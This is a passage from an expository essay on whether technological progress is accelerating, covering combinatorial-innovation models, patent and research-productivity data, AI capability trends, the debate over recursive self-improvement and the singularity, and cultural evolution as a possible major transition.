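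If every combination works and people lose no items, two items form one combination, so the next step has 3 items. Those three form three pairs and one triple, bringing the total to 7. Seven items form 120 combinations, bringing the total to 127, and the step after that has about 1.7 × 10^38. The equation counts some items more than once because it repeats the old combinations at every step, but correcting this hardly slows the growth. The sequence becomes 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10^17.

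If only one combination in a hundred works, the same rule produces a long period of little change before change speeds up. Fractions in the table stand for progress towards the next whole item.

| Step | Number of items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 25 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 2.9 |
| 70 | 4.2 |
| 80 | 8.1 |
| 81 | 10.6 |
| 82 | 26 |
| 83 | about 740,000 |
| 84 | a number with over 200,000 digits |

The rule is the same around step 80 as before. Each new item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, since people can add it to every combination they could already make. Each wait is therefore at most about half as long as the one before. Cortês and colleagues put the explosion at step 85 instead of 84, apparently because they count the start as the first step.

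Losses rarely lead to a lasting balance. In this example, the stock shrinks to nothing if people lose more than 0.5 percent of items at each step, and explodes if they lose less. A loss of 0.1 percent delays the explosion by only nine steps. In *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, Andrecut (2023) modelled innovation spreading between neighbouring places and also found that some waves of innovation sustained themselves while others ended in extinction.

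*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) claims that the equation roughly describes the growing complexity of molecules since the Big Bang, of species over four billion years and of human tools. If so, a single process would underlie all three, as the telescoping argument requires. But many different processes start slowly and then rise sharply. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) uses world output over the past 2,000 years as a test case and mentions two simpler explanations for the same curve: population growth, and a single rise in the rate of innovation over a century or two, when the world economy changed.

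### From combinations to a hyperbola

The milestone lists don't have even steps, because their intervals range from billions of years to a few decades. Bellina and colleagues therefore rewrite the equation for continuous time. They ignore losses and include changes to single items. They also assume that a combination of i items succeeds in proportion to α multiplied by itself i times, so each extra part lowers the chance of success by the same factor. All the combinations of M items then add up to (1 + α)^M − 1. They drop the 1, which soon makes no difference, and get

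dM/dt = ν(1 + α)^M = νe^(βM), where β = ln(1 + α).

The constant ν sets the time scale, and each new milestone multiplies the rate by 1 + α. If ρ stands for the rate dM/dt, then ρ itself grows at

dρ/dt = βρ × dM/dt = βρ².

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with the rate of milestones in place of the number of people. Its solution is ρ = 1/(β(T − t)), which has the same form as Korotayev's formula.

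For Modis's list, Bellina and colleagues obtain a β of 0.513, so each milestone should raise the rate by 67 percent. In the list itself, the rate slightly more than doubles at an average step, rising about 130-million-fold in 25 steps, from one milestone in six billion years to one in 45 years. At 67 percent a step, the same rise would take about 36 steps. Bellina and colleagues acknowledge that the continuous version can go wrong when milestones are far apart. The derivation also can't show that milestones arise by combination, since a list made from the digits of pi fits the same curve. And it is unclear what combining the Cambrian explosion with the first mammals would mean.

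The infinity in this solution comes from treating time as continuous. In a discrete model, each step adds a finite number of items. Real invention has something like steps, since nobody can build on a device before someone has made it. But the discrete model is still unrealistic, because it produces a number with over 200,000 digits at step 84.

In this solution, halving the time left until the singularity doubles the population but adds only about 1.4 milestones, however many came before.

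### Patents without a singularity

Bellina and colleagues also applied their model to United States patents from 1800 to 2020. The patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies it uses, so a patent is a combination of codes. The number of patents has grown roughly exponentially since about 1900, but the number of distinct codes rose in a nearly straight line until 1980.

In their model, the number of patents doubles with roughly every 16,600 new codes. By 2020 there were 160,586 codes, and the model gives about 821 new patents for each code added. If the patent office adds the same number of codes every year, patents double at regular intervals, which is exponential growth without a singularity.

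The patent model does not produce a singularity because it lacks the feedback in the milestone model, where new milestones speed up later ones. New patents do not speed up the arrival of codes. The researchers took the steady rise in codes from the data and did not explain it. Their result therefore shows that combination need not lead to a singularity, but it can't show that technology as a whole lacks such feedback.

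The choice of years also affects the result. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, fitted a hyperbola to the latest part of the US patent record and got a singularity in 2027. They found slower patterns of growth in earlier periods and said it was hard to choose which years to use. Patent counts also depend on the patent office, whose new management policies had caused a drop in the series.

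Links between fields provide better evidence for a feedback loop. In *Technology networks*, Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018) looked for pairs of fields in which patents in one came before patents in the other, in the same region, more often than chance would predict. The resulting network was compatible with a growing group of fields that stimulate each other. However, patents in one field could also follow patents in another because both fields respond to the same new demand.

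### When people stop using old inventions

In the adjacent-possible equation, people can combine the oldest item as easily as the newest. In *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (2016), Solé, Amor and Valverde asked what happens if inventions become less useful as they age. They measured an invention's age by the number of newer inventions, not in years.

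In one version, an invention's usefulness falls as a power of its age, measured by the number of inventions that came after it. If each new invention combines two old ones, growth is exponential when the power is exactly one half. An invention with 10,000 successors is then a tenth as likely to become part of a new one as an invention with 100. Growth is hyperbolic and has a singularity if the power is smaller, and is slower than exponential if it is larger. When each new invention combines k old ones and the power is γ, the condition for a singularity is k(1 − γ) > 1.

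In the other version, each newer invention reduces an old one's usefulness by a fixed percentage. Old inventions then drop out of use almost completely, and the usable stock stops growing. In the researchers' example, it levels off at the equivalent of 500,000 fully usable inventions. The number of possible pairs then stays constant too, so people make the same number of inventions each year. Solé and colleagues call the growing mass of forgotten inventions a "black hole".

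Early growth in this version still looks hyperbolic. A curve fitted to it would give a date for the singularity, but growth would become linear instead.

If better storage, such as libraries or search engines, halves the rate at which inventions age, the usable stock doubles and the number of possible pairs quadruples. The final pace of invention is therefore four times as high but still constant. For invention to keep accelerating, people would have to keep improving storage.

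Technology seems to have both kinds of memory. The screw is about two thousand years old, and engineers still use it in new machines. But few of them know enough about steam locomotives to borrow from their valve gear. Solé and colleagues did not intend their model to reproduce the patent record, so we can't use it to decide which kind of ageing is more realistic.

### Skill loss in Tasmania

These equations include inventions but not the people who make and remember them. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) includes these people to explain why Tasmanians had so few tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items, while mainland Australians had almost all of these and hundreds more.

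Archaeologists have found signs that Tasmanians lost tools they once had. At Rocky Cape, a site on the north coast, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanished. Fish bones also vanished, although one archaeologist has suggested that the fish came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered.

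In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next generation's teacher. A larger group has more chances of producing such a learner. With the distribution of results that Henrich assumed, the expected change in skill per generation is

b(ln N + 0.58) − a,

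where N is the number of people who learn from each other, a is how far the typical learner falls short of the teacher, and b is how much learners vary. The table sets b at 1 and compares an easier skill, with a at 6, and a harder one, with a at 8.

| People learning from each other | Easier skill | Harder skill |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| 1,000 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | +3.8 | +1.8 |

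If the sea splits a population of 10,000 and leaves 1,000 people on an island, the islanders keep improving at an easier skill but gradually lose a harder one. It takes at least about 1,700 people to maintain the harder skill, compared with about 230 for the easier one. Better teaching can make up for a small population.

Population size has a weaker effect in Henrich's model than in Kremer's, where doubling the population doubles the rate of improvement. In Henrich's model, each doubling adds only 0.7 to the change per generation. Larger groups still learn faster, but the model does not support the specific strength of feedback that hyperbolic population growth requires.

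### The case against population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that the result depends on everyone copying the best person. In simulations where learners copied a parent or followed the majority, population size had no such effect. When learners copied people at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents, although some people later improve their skills by learning from others.

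Vaesen and colleagues also question whether lower skill leads to simpler tools. They imagine a fishing community that loses some of its members, and its daily catch with nets falls from 100 fish to 90. Henrich assumes people will switch to a simpler method, such as a hand line. But they might instead practise more, trade for food or carry on with the nets because fewer people need fewer fish.

The evidence from real societies is mixed. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. The comparison can't show whether the larger populations or the better tools came first, since better tools also help feed more people. Mark Collard later joined Vaesen in criticising the population-size explanation. *Population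 thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions a further objection, that some small populations maintain highly complex technologies.

Even the Tasmanian decline is disputed. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of the archaeology which argues that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but were making more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes. If that is right, the loss of complexity that Henrich's model is meant to explain never happened. The model may still describe how some skills disappear, but Tasmania can't be its main evidence. Kremer's comparison of regions also relied on Tasmania, so the two arguments aren't independent evidence for the effect of population.

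### Partly connected groups

Experiments can vary group size while keeping everything else the same. Fay and colleagues had 543 students make paper planes in chains of eight generations. When each student saw one plane from the generation before, the planes flew 1.2 metres further by the end. When students saw two or four planes, there was no clear improvement. The best plane at the start was better in larger groups, but students had to study every plane they were shown, and they copied less accurately as the number rose.

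*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment with the opposite result. People who could learn a task, such as tying complex knots, from five others did much better than people who could learn from only one. Those with five teachers could choose whom to watch. Having more teachers seems to help when learners can quickly find the best one, but to hinder them when they must sort through everything themselves.

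Too much contact can also slow cultural change. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, asked students to mix ingredients into a remedy for a virus. The 144 students worked in groups of six, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*. They began with six ingredients, and certain mixtures of three unlocked new ones along two separate paths. After the third discovery on each path, students could progress only by combining ingredients from both.

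In half of the 24 groups, all six members saw each other's remedies after every trial. In the other half, members worked in three pairs, and halfway through the experiment, one member at a time began occasionally moving to another pair.

| Groups that reached the third discovery | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| On path A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| On path B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
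| On both paths | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Fully connected groups did better at first because everyone quickly copied the best remedy. That left each group on one path, and these groups reached their best result after about 35 of the 72 trials. The pairs progressed more slowly but often explored different paths, and all seven groups that reached the end of both paths combined them. In three of the five groups that failed, every pair had taken the same path. In the other two, the pairs abandoned their different paths for a single one after they met.

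Derex and Boyd designed the task to reward variety, and copying a discovery was easy. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups would also lose more skills, so they think there is probably an optimal level of contact between groups. If everyone can see everyone else's work, people may therefore improve known designs quickly but explore fewer alternatives.

### How long the loop can run

In these models, acceleration can come from more parts to combine, more people to combine them or better ways of remembering them, without any special law of evolution. The models therefore make a long acceleration less mysterious, but they also remove a reason to think that it is heading towards a successor, because they apply equally well to items that have nothing to do with one.

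They also don't determine how long acceleration lasts. In the adjacent-possible equation, someone tries every combination at every step. But 300 items already form about 2 × 10^90 combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so inventors soon have more possibilities than they could test. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that the limit on growth may be people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, not a shortage of ideas. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version of the equation in which the number of inventors limits growth, but leave it for future work. AI that does research could raise this limit if it can both propose and test ideas.

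Past growth is a poor guide to which model applies, so extrapolating from it can give the wrong forecast. Cortês and colleagues also tried a version in which people mostly improve single items and rarely combine them. The number of items grew by a steady 1 percent per step for about 200 steps, then exploded with almost no warning. In the model with fast ageing, growth looked hyperbolic at first but then became linear.

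## Is the pace still rising?

The telescoping argument's fifth premise is that the acceleration will continue. Recent measurements are a better guide to this than long-run growth, but researchers measure different things. Some count inventions, some estimate how much inventions raise output, and others track the abilities of a single technology, usually AI. These measures can move in opposite directions. Firms may file more patents every year while incomes grow more slowly, and AI could improve for years before it changes much on farms or in hospitals.

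### Research productivity

For about half a century, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip roughly every two years, a pattern that people in the industry call Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, worked out how much research this took. Their measure is

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers.

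The effective number of researchers is an industry's research spending divided by a researcher's wage, so money spent on equipment is counted as if it had paid for people. Between 1971 and 2014, the growth rate of chip density hardly changed, but this number rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its starting level, or by between 6 and 7 percent a year. At that rate it halves about every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort each decade to keep chip density growing at the same rate.

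What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews similar results from other fields. Research on corn and soybeans grew at least sixfold while yields kept rising at the same rate. Most listed American firms got less sales growth per researcher from one decade to the next, and other economists found the same for firms in Germany and China. But cotton and wheat yields grew steadily for long periods without extra research, and medical research sometimes became more productive, mostly before 1990.

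One objection is that these studies measure the wrong results. Crop scientists also work on resistance to pests and drought, which may not show up in an average year's yield. But such work could explain the whole measured decline in the productivity of corn research only if the share of research aimed at yields had fallen by 83 to 95 percent, which is hard to believe, according to the review.

A better objection is that percentages make steady work look like decline. A cook who invents one recipe a year adds 10 percent to a book of ten recipes but only 1 percent to a book of a hundred, even though inventing recipes has not become harder. According to the review, growth models already allow for this, because researchers get better equipment as the economy grows. Percentages are the right measure for the telescoping argument anyway, because it depends on the pace rising, and one recipe a year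 is a constant pace.

Progress can speed up even while research productivity falls. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that more people can work in parallel, and that shared methods and results save them from repeating work. Progress keeps accelerating as long as these gains outweigh the growing difficulty of each improvement. But the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever, and population growth is slowing.

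### Patents and economic growth

Studies that measure research by a firm's sales can't distinguish a shortage of ideas from difficulty in making money from them. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate the two with 45 years of data on patents by American firms. Patents per unit of research effort had risen on average, and patents were still associated with about as much growth in output per worker as before. The growth that patents did not account for had declined. Asterisk magazine likewise suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than to find.

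Patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas, because a firm can patent a trivial change or file several patents where it once filed one. The result still weakens the claim that inventors are running out of things to invent, but it doesn't show that inventions are changing life faster.

The economist Robert Gordon gave the best-known evidence of a slowdown in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). In the United States, total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it) grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, but by only about 0.6 percent a year from 1970 to 2014, despite a partial recovery when firms adopted computers and the internet. Gordon argues that growth slowed because electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine transformed daily life in ways that can happen only once. Better taps, for example, change a household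 much less than getting indoor plumbing did.

Gordon's figures end before the current wave of AI, and productivity statistics miss some benefits, such as free online services. But those statistics also missed much of the benefit of earlier advances such as clean water and antibiotics. Gordon's figures and the slower growth of world output since 1973 make it hard to argue that the economic effects of technology have been accelerating throughout.

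### The disruption index

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that scientific papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. They used the CD index, which compares how often later work cites a paper with how often it cites the paper's own sources. If scientists cite the new paper and stop citing its sources, it has probably replaced them. If they cite both, it has probably built on them. The formula is

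CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the sources. If these are 6, 2 and 2 within five years, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. But if the database has lost the new paper's list of references, all eight papers that cite it count towards F, B and R fall to 0, and the index rises to its maximum of 1.

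Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that references missing from the data explain much of the measured decline in disruptiveness. A fault in the plotting software had left 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 out of the published charts, although they still counted in the averages. Most entries with that score had no recorded references. The researchers checked random samples of the original documents and found references in 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents.

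Records have become more complete, so these false scores of 1 have become rarer and the average has fallen. Without them, the decline almost vanishes for papers and shrinks substantially for patents. Holst and colleagues also shuffled the citations at random, keeping the entries without references, and got nearly the same decline. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains even without those entries. The size of any real decline is disputed, but the original charts greatly exaggerate it.

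### AI capabilities

Most of the evidence that anything is speeding up comes from AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The length grows about 3.6-fold in a year at the first rate and about 17-fold at the second.

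METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20 percent. The tasks are mostly in software, and the measure requires only a 50 percent success rate. METR said in May 2026 that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best system had already reached at least that level. The measure therefore can't show whether the faster doubling has continued.

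The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. It found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. On this index, AI progress sped up around 2024 and has continued at a fairly steady pace since. That resembles one of Hanson's jumps to a faster rate more than a curve that keeps getting steeper, though two and a half years is too short to tell them apart.

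Faster progress in AI has not yet changed measured output much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

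### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The most direct way AI could keep the acceleration going is by improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first copied short pieces of code from chatbots, then began to use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and can write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says its Claude models write 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before it released a preview of its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold.

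Both figures are self-reported, and lines of code are a poor measure of research because an agent may write ten lines where a careful programmer would write two. Anthropic staff also estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, but the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since.

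Other figures measure research more directly. Anthropic compared Claude's choices of what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the previous year's models. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, but its own models produced these ratings. It also reported in a system card, a document published with a new model, that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up in its progress.

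The software developer Willison (2026) posted an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Researchers probably wouldn't use the agents this much if the agents were useless, but the chart doesn't measure what OpenAI gained from the spending.

A test by METR comes closer to measuring results. It used a public contest in which programmers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. It also reports METR's estimate that each further 1 percent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version of the training code and up to $10,000 each for computing. So far, AI agents have contributed only a little to the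 contest.

### When would AI progress sustain itself?

Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas broke down when parents began to have fewer children. AI might restart it if better AI does more research and that research produces better AI. Each advance makes AI a better researcher but leaves harder ideas to find, so the loop will speed up only if the gain in ability outweighs the added difficulty.

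Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three quantities:

(return to research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1.

Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a system of a given ability. The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each 1 percent increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises, and with a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort needed to keep improving at the same pace.

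They estimate from past systems that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. Progress therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort. This threshold is equivalent to a compounded increase in research effort of nearly 17 percent per point, or about 15 percent on their logarithmic measure. The table shows what happens above and below the threshold, assuming that the number of human researchers and computers stays fixed, progress is proportional to research effort, and the first doubling takes a year.

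| Research gained per index point | Research effort after efficiency doubles | Months for each successive doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.5 times | 12, 16, 22, 30 |
| 17% | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 23% | 2.5 times | 12, 10, 8, 6 |

In the top row, AI contributes a great deal to its own improvement, but progress still slows. In the bottom row, each doubling takes less time than the last, as in the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, and any number of doublings would fit into five years.

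Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. They spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points by which Claude models had improved since February 2025. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over those 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and the gains in METR's survey would give only 2 to 4 percent per point. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining itself, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

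This conclusion is fragile because estimates of how fast efficiency improves range from less than threefold to tenfold a year. If it improves tenfold while research effort only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold drops to between 7 and 8 percent per point, below the estimate of 9 percent. Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal use of coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

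The calculation also leaves out money. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more computers, and more computers make better AI. This second loop is slower than the first but adds to it. It can run into its own limits, such as power supplies, local opposition to data centres and the size of the economy.

### Why a loop might stall

Even a loop above the threshold may not stay there, because AI might speed up only some parts of research, and the rest would then limit the pace. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Experiments could be such a bottleneck, since an AI that thinks of a thousand experiments a day gains little if there are only enough computers to run ten. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing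 in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that did not produce a final model.

Agents may also use up the easy improvements quickly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. The first hour's work looks impressive, but it doesn't show how many apples the robot will pick by evening. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

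AI could also become very good at improving AI without becoming much better at anything else. Agents learn most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to such tasks is more likely in the near future than a general one. AI might then solve old mathematical problems while medicine and construction change slowly.

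None of this rules out a long acceleration. Two researchers who co-wrote the paper said in a 2026 note for METR that they did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming. Some people at the laboratories expect much more. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective computing power, which combines computers and efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, was 8 percent.

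Clark's forecast could come true without the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described. In the model above, even if each AI does all the research on its successor, progress can still slow from one generation to the next if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad goes further in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that AI may reach human level but disputes the growth rates the claim requires. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad says such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

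He thinks the evidence points the other way. Ideas become harder to find in most fields. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, and argues that even a cleverer angler would be left with the harder ones. He also cites bottlenecks and physical limits. The transistors in the best chips, for example, are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

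The comparison with fishing shows that a better researcher can't stop research from getting harder, but not that the difficulty will grow faster than the researcher improves. Cunningham and colleagues include the same growing difficulty in their model, and the outcome still depends on the parameter values.

Thorstad's last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. He cites chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting. But whether a gain is linear can depend on the scale. In the Elo system that chess players use, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad also asks his opponents for a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's task lengths are now a candidate, although they cover a narrow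 range of tasks and computing power has grown exponentially alongside them.

Thorstad is more persuasive about how long growth would have to last. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that a more intelligent designer produces a proportionately more intelligent system, citing the large difference between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. The same applies to current measurements of AI. If next year's figures put the feedback above the threshold, they would show that AI progress was accelerating then, but not that the acceleration would continue through many generations of machines.

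However, a successor could arrive without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow to be the explosion that Bostrom and others describe. But if growth continued at that rate, the thousandfold increase would still happen well within a lifetime.

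## Is human culture turning groups into a new kind of organism?

A successor could be a machine, but it could also be a larger whole made up of people. Living things have joined into larger ones several times before. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry looked for what these events had in common. Genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell, single cells formed animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies. In each case, units that had reproduced separately came to reproduce as parts of something larger.

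Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also counted new ways of passing on information as major transitions, most recently human language. But a new way of passing on information needn't produce a new organism, since people who talk to each other still have their own children. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, therefore separates changes in how information is passed on from the narrower group of transitions that also create a new reproducing unit. Human groups could become organisms only through a transition of the narrower kind.

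### How cells could become a body

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, Germany, uses an imaginary pond to explain how single cells evolved into bodies. The cells in the pond have used up most of the oxygen, so they grow well only at the surface, and they can stay there only by sticking to a reed. One cell settles on each reed and divides until its descendants form a mat. Eventually the mat gets too heavy and sinks. A cell from another mat can then drift to the empty reed and start a new mat.

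The cells are only competing for oxygen, but the mats already meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The mats differ, some last longer and send out more founders, and each new mat resembles the one its founder came from. Cells that grow fast but make a weak mat do well only until it sinks. In the long run, selection between mats therefore favours cells that make the sticky glue that holds the mat together, even though making it slows their growth.

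A mutant that makes no glue can still cheat, because it outgrows its neighbours while their glue holds it up. Starting each mat from one cell limits the damage. Suppose a tenth of the cells in a mat are cheats. If each new mat grows from a single cell, nine in ten contain only glue-makers, and the rest contain only cheats and soon sink. If each new mat starts from a hundred mixed cells, nearly every mat begins with some cheats, and their share then grows. Most animals likewise begin as a single fertilised egg, although cancer shows that conflict between cells never disappears completely.

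Reproduction moves to the larger unit when the cells divide the work. Some build the mat and die with it, while others leave to found new mats. Rainey reports that bacteria have evolved such life cycles in laboratory experiments. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) adds that the founders can come from the cheats, which are bad at building a mat but can start new ones. Like a mat-builder, a human muscle cell has no descendants after the body dies. Only egg and sperm cells can start a new body.

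### Waring and Wood's theory

The economist Timothy Waring and the ecologist Zachary Wood, of the University of Maine, think culture has brought humans partway through a similar change. In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021), they argue that culture now often solves problems before genes can, because it changes faster. More and more of the useful information people inherit is therefore cultural. The most important cultural solutions also belong to groups, since nobody can run a hospital or a water supply alone. As people come to depend on these solutions, the group gradually replaces the individual as the unit that adapts. Waring and Wood also argue that larger groups invent more, which reinforces the process.

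A preprint of their 2025 paper, *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, divides the process into three stages.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genes limit what people can learn | Stone tools hardly changed for nearly two million years |
| 2 | Genes and culture evolve together | Bigger brains, dairying and lactase persistence |
| 3 | Culture solves problems before genes respond | Caesarean sections, fertility treatment |

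Waring and Wood estimate that humanity has recently entered the third stage but is still a long way from completing the transition.

Waring and Wood's main evidence for the third stage is medical. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died, so selection against difficult births is weaker. As a result, a daughter born by caesarean is slightly more likely to need one herself. Their evidence about groups comes from history. The first farmers were less healthy than the foragers before them, but farming states spread anyway because they were better organised and armed. The formation of the Kuba kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, mixed peoples who had been genetically distinct. Waring and Wood conclude that cultural groups can keep competing even when the genetic differences between them disappear.

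These examples show that medicine can weaken selection on particular traits, but not that culture generally solves problems before genes adapt to them. Lactase persistence still spread among European herders even though they could make cheese, which has less lactose than milk, and selection on immunity grew stronger after people began to farm. Weaker selection can also lead to genetic change by allowing harmful variants to become more common.

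### Two ways to measure the transition

In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Waring asks whether a person's genes or the country they live in matters more to how their life turns out. The preprint proposes two measures that would make such questions more precise:

T_P = C / (C + G)

T_ω = variation in fitness between groups / total variation in fitness.

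C is the share of the variation between people in some trait that is explained by culture, and G is the share explained by genes. If culture explains 30 percent and genes 20 percent, T_P is 0.6. Fitness in the second formula can be the number of children a person has. The table gives T_ω for two imaginary pairs of groups, with three women in each group.

| | Children in group A | Children in group B | T_ω |
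|---|---|---|---|
| The group matters little | 0, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.09 |
| The group matters a lot | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.6 |

Both measures should start near 0 and approach 1 as the transition nears completion. Waring and Wood give no value for either when they estimate how far the transition has gone, so no direct measurement supports their claim that it is accelerating. They also concede that it may be impossible to separate genes from culture for a trait such as cooperation.

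Even good data might mislead. If half the children in a country go to school, schooling explains much of the difference in how well people read, but if all of them go to equally good schools, it explains none, and genes account for more of the remaining differences. T_P would therefore fall just as everyone came to depend on schools. T_ω can also mislead, for a different reason. Women in Niger have about six children on average, while women in South Korea have fewer than one. This difference raises T_ω for the world, but it doesn't make either country more like an organism. A high T_ω means that groups affect how many children people have, which is possible even if the groups have no offspring of their own.

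### Do societies reproduce?

Nejad Kourki (2025) argues in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* that the lack of offspring is the main reason to reject the theory. He argues that a new evolutionary individual must reproduce as a whole, so that selection can favour the wholes that leave more descendants.

He draws on the biologist Daniel McShea, who distinguishes three ways for one living thing to replace others. It can last longer, like a single-celled organism that survives bad times in a dormant state. It can grow, like a stand of aspen that spreads over a hillside from one root system. Or it can leave more offspring. McShea thinks only leaving more offspring produces complex adaptations, because it tests many variations at once. Human societies mostly last or grow. A country that conquers its neighbour, for example, has grown rather than reproduced.

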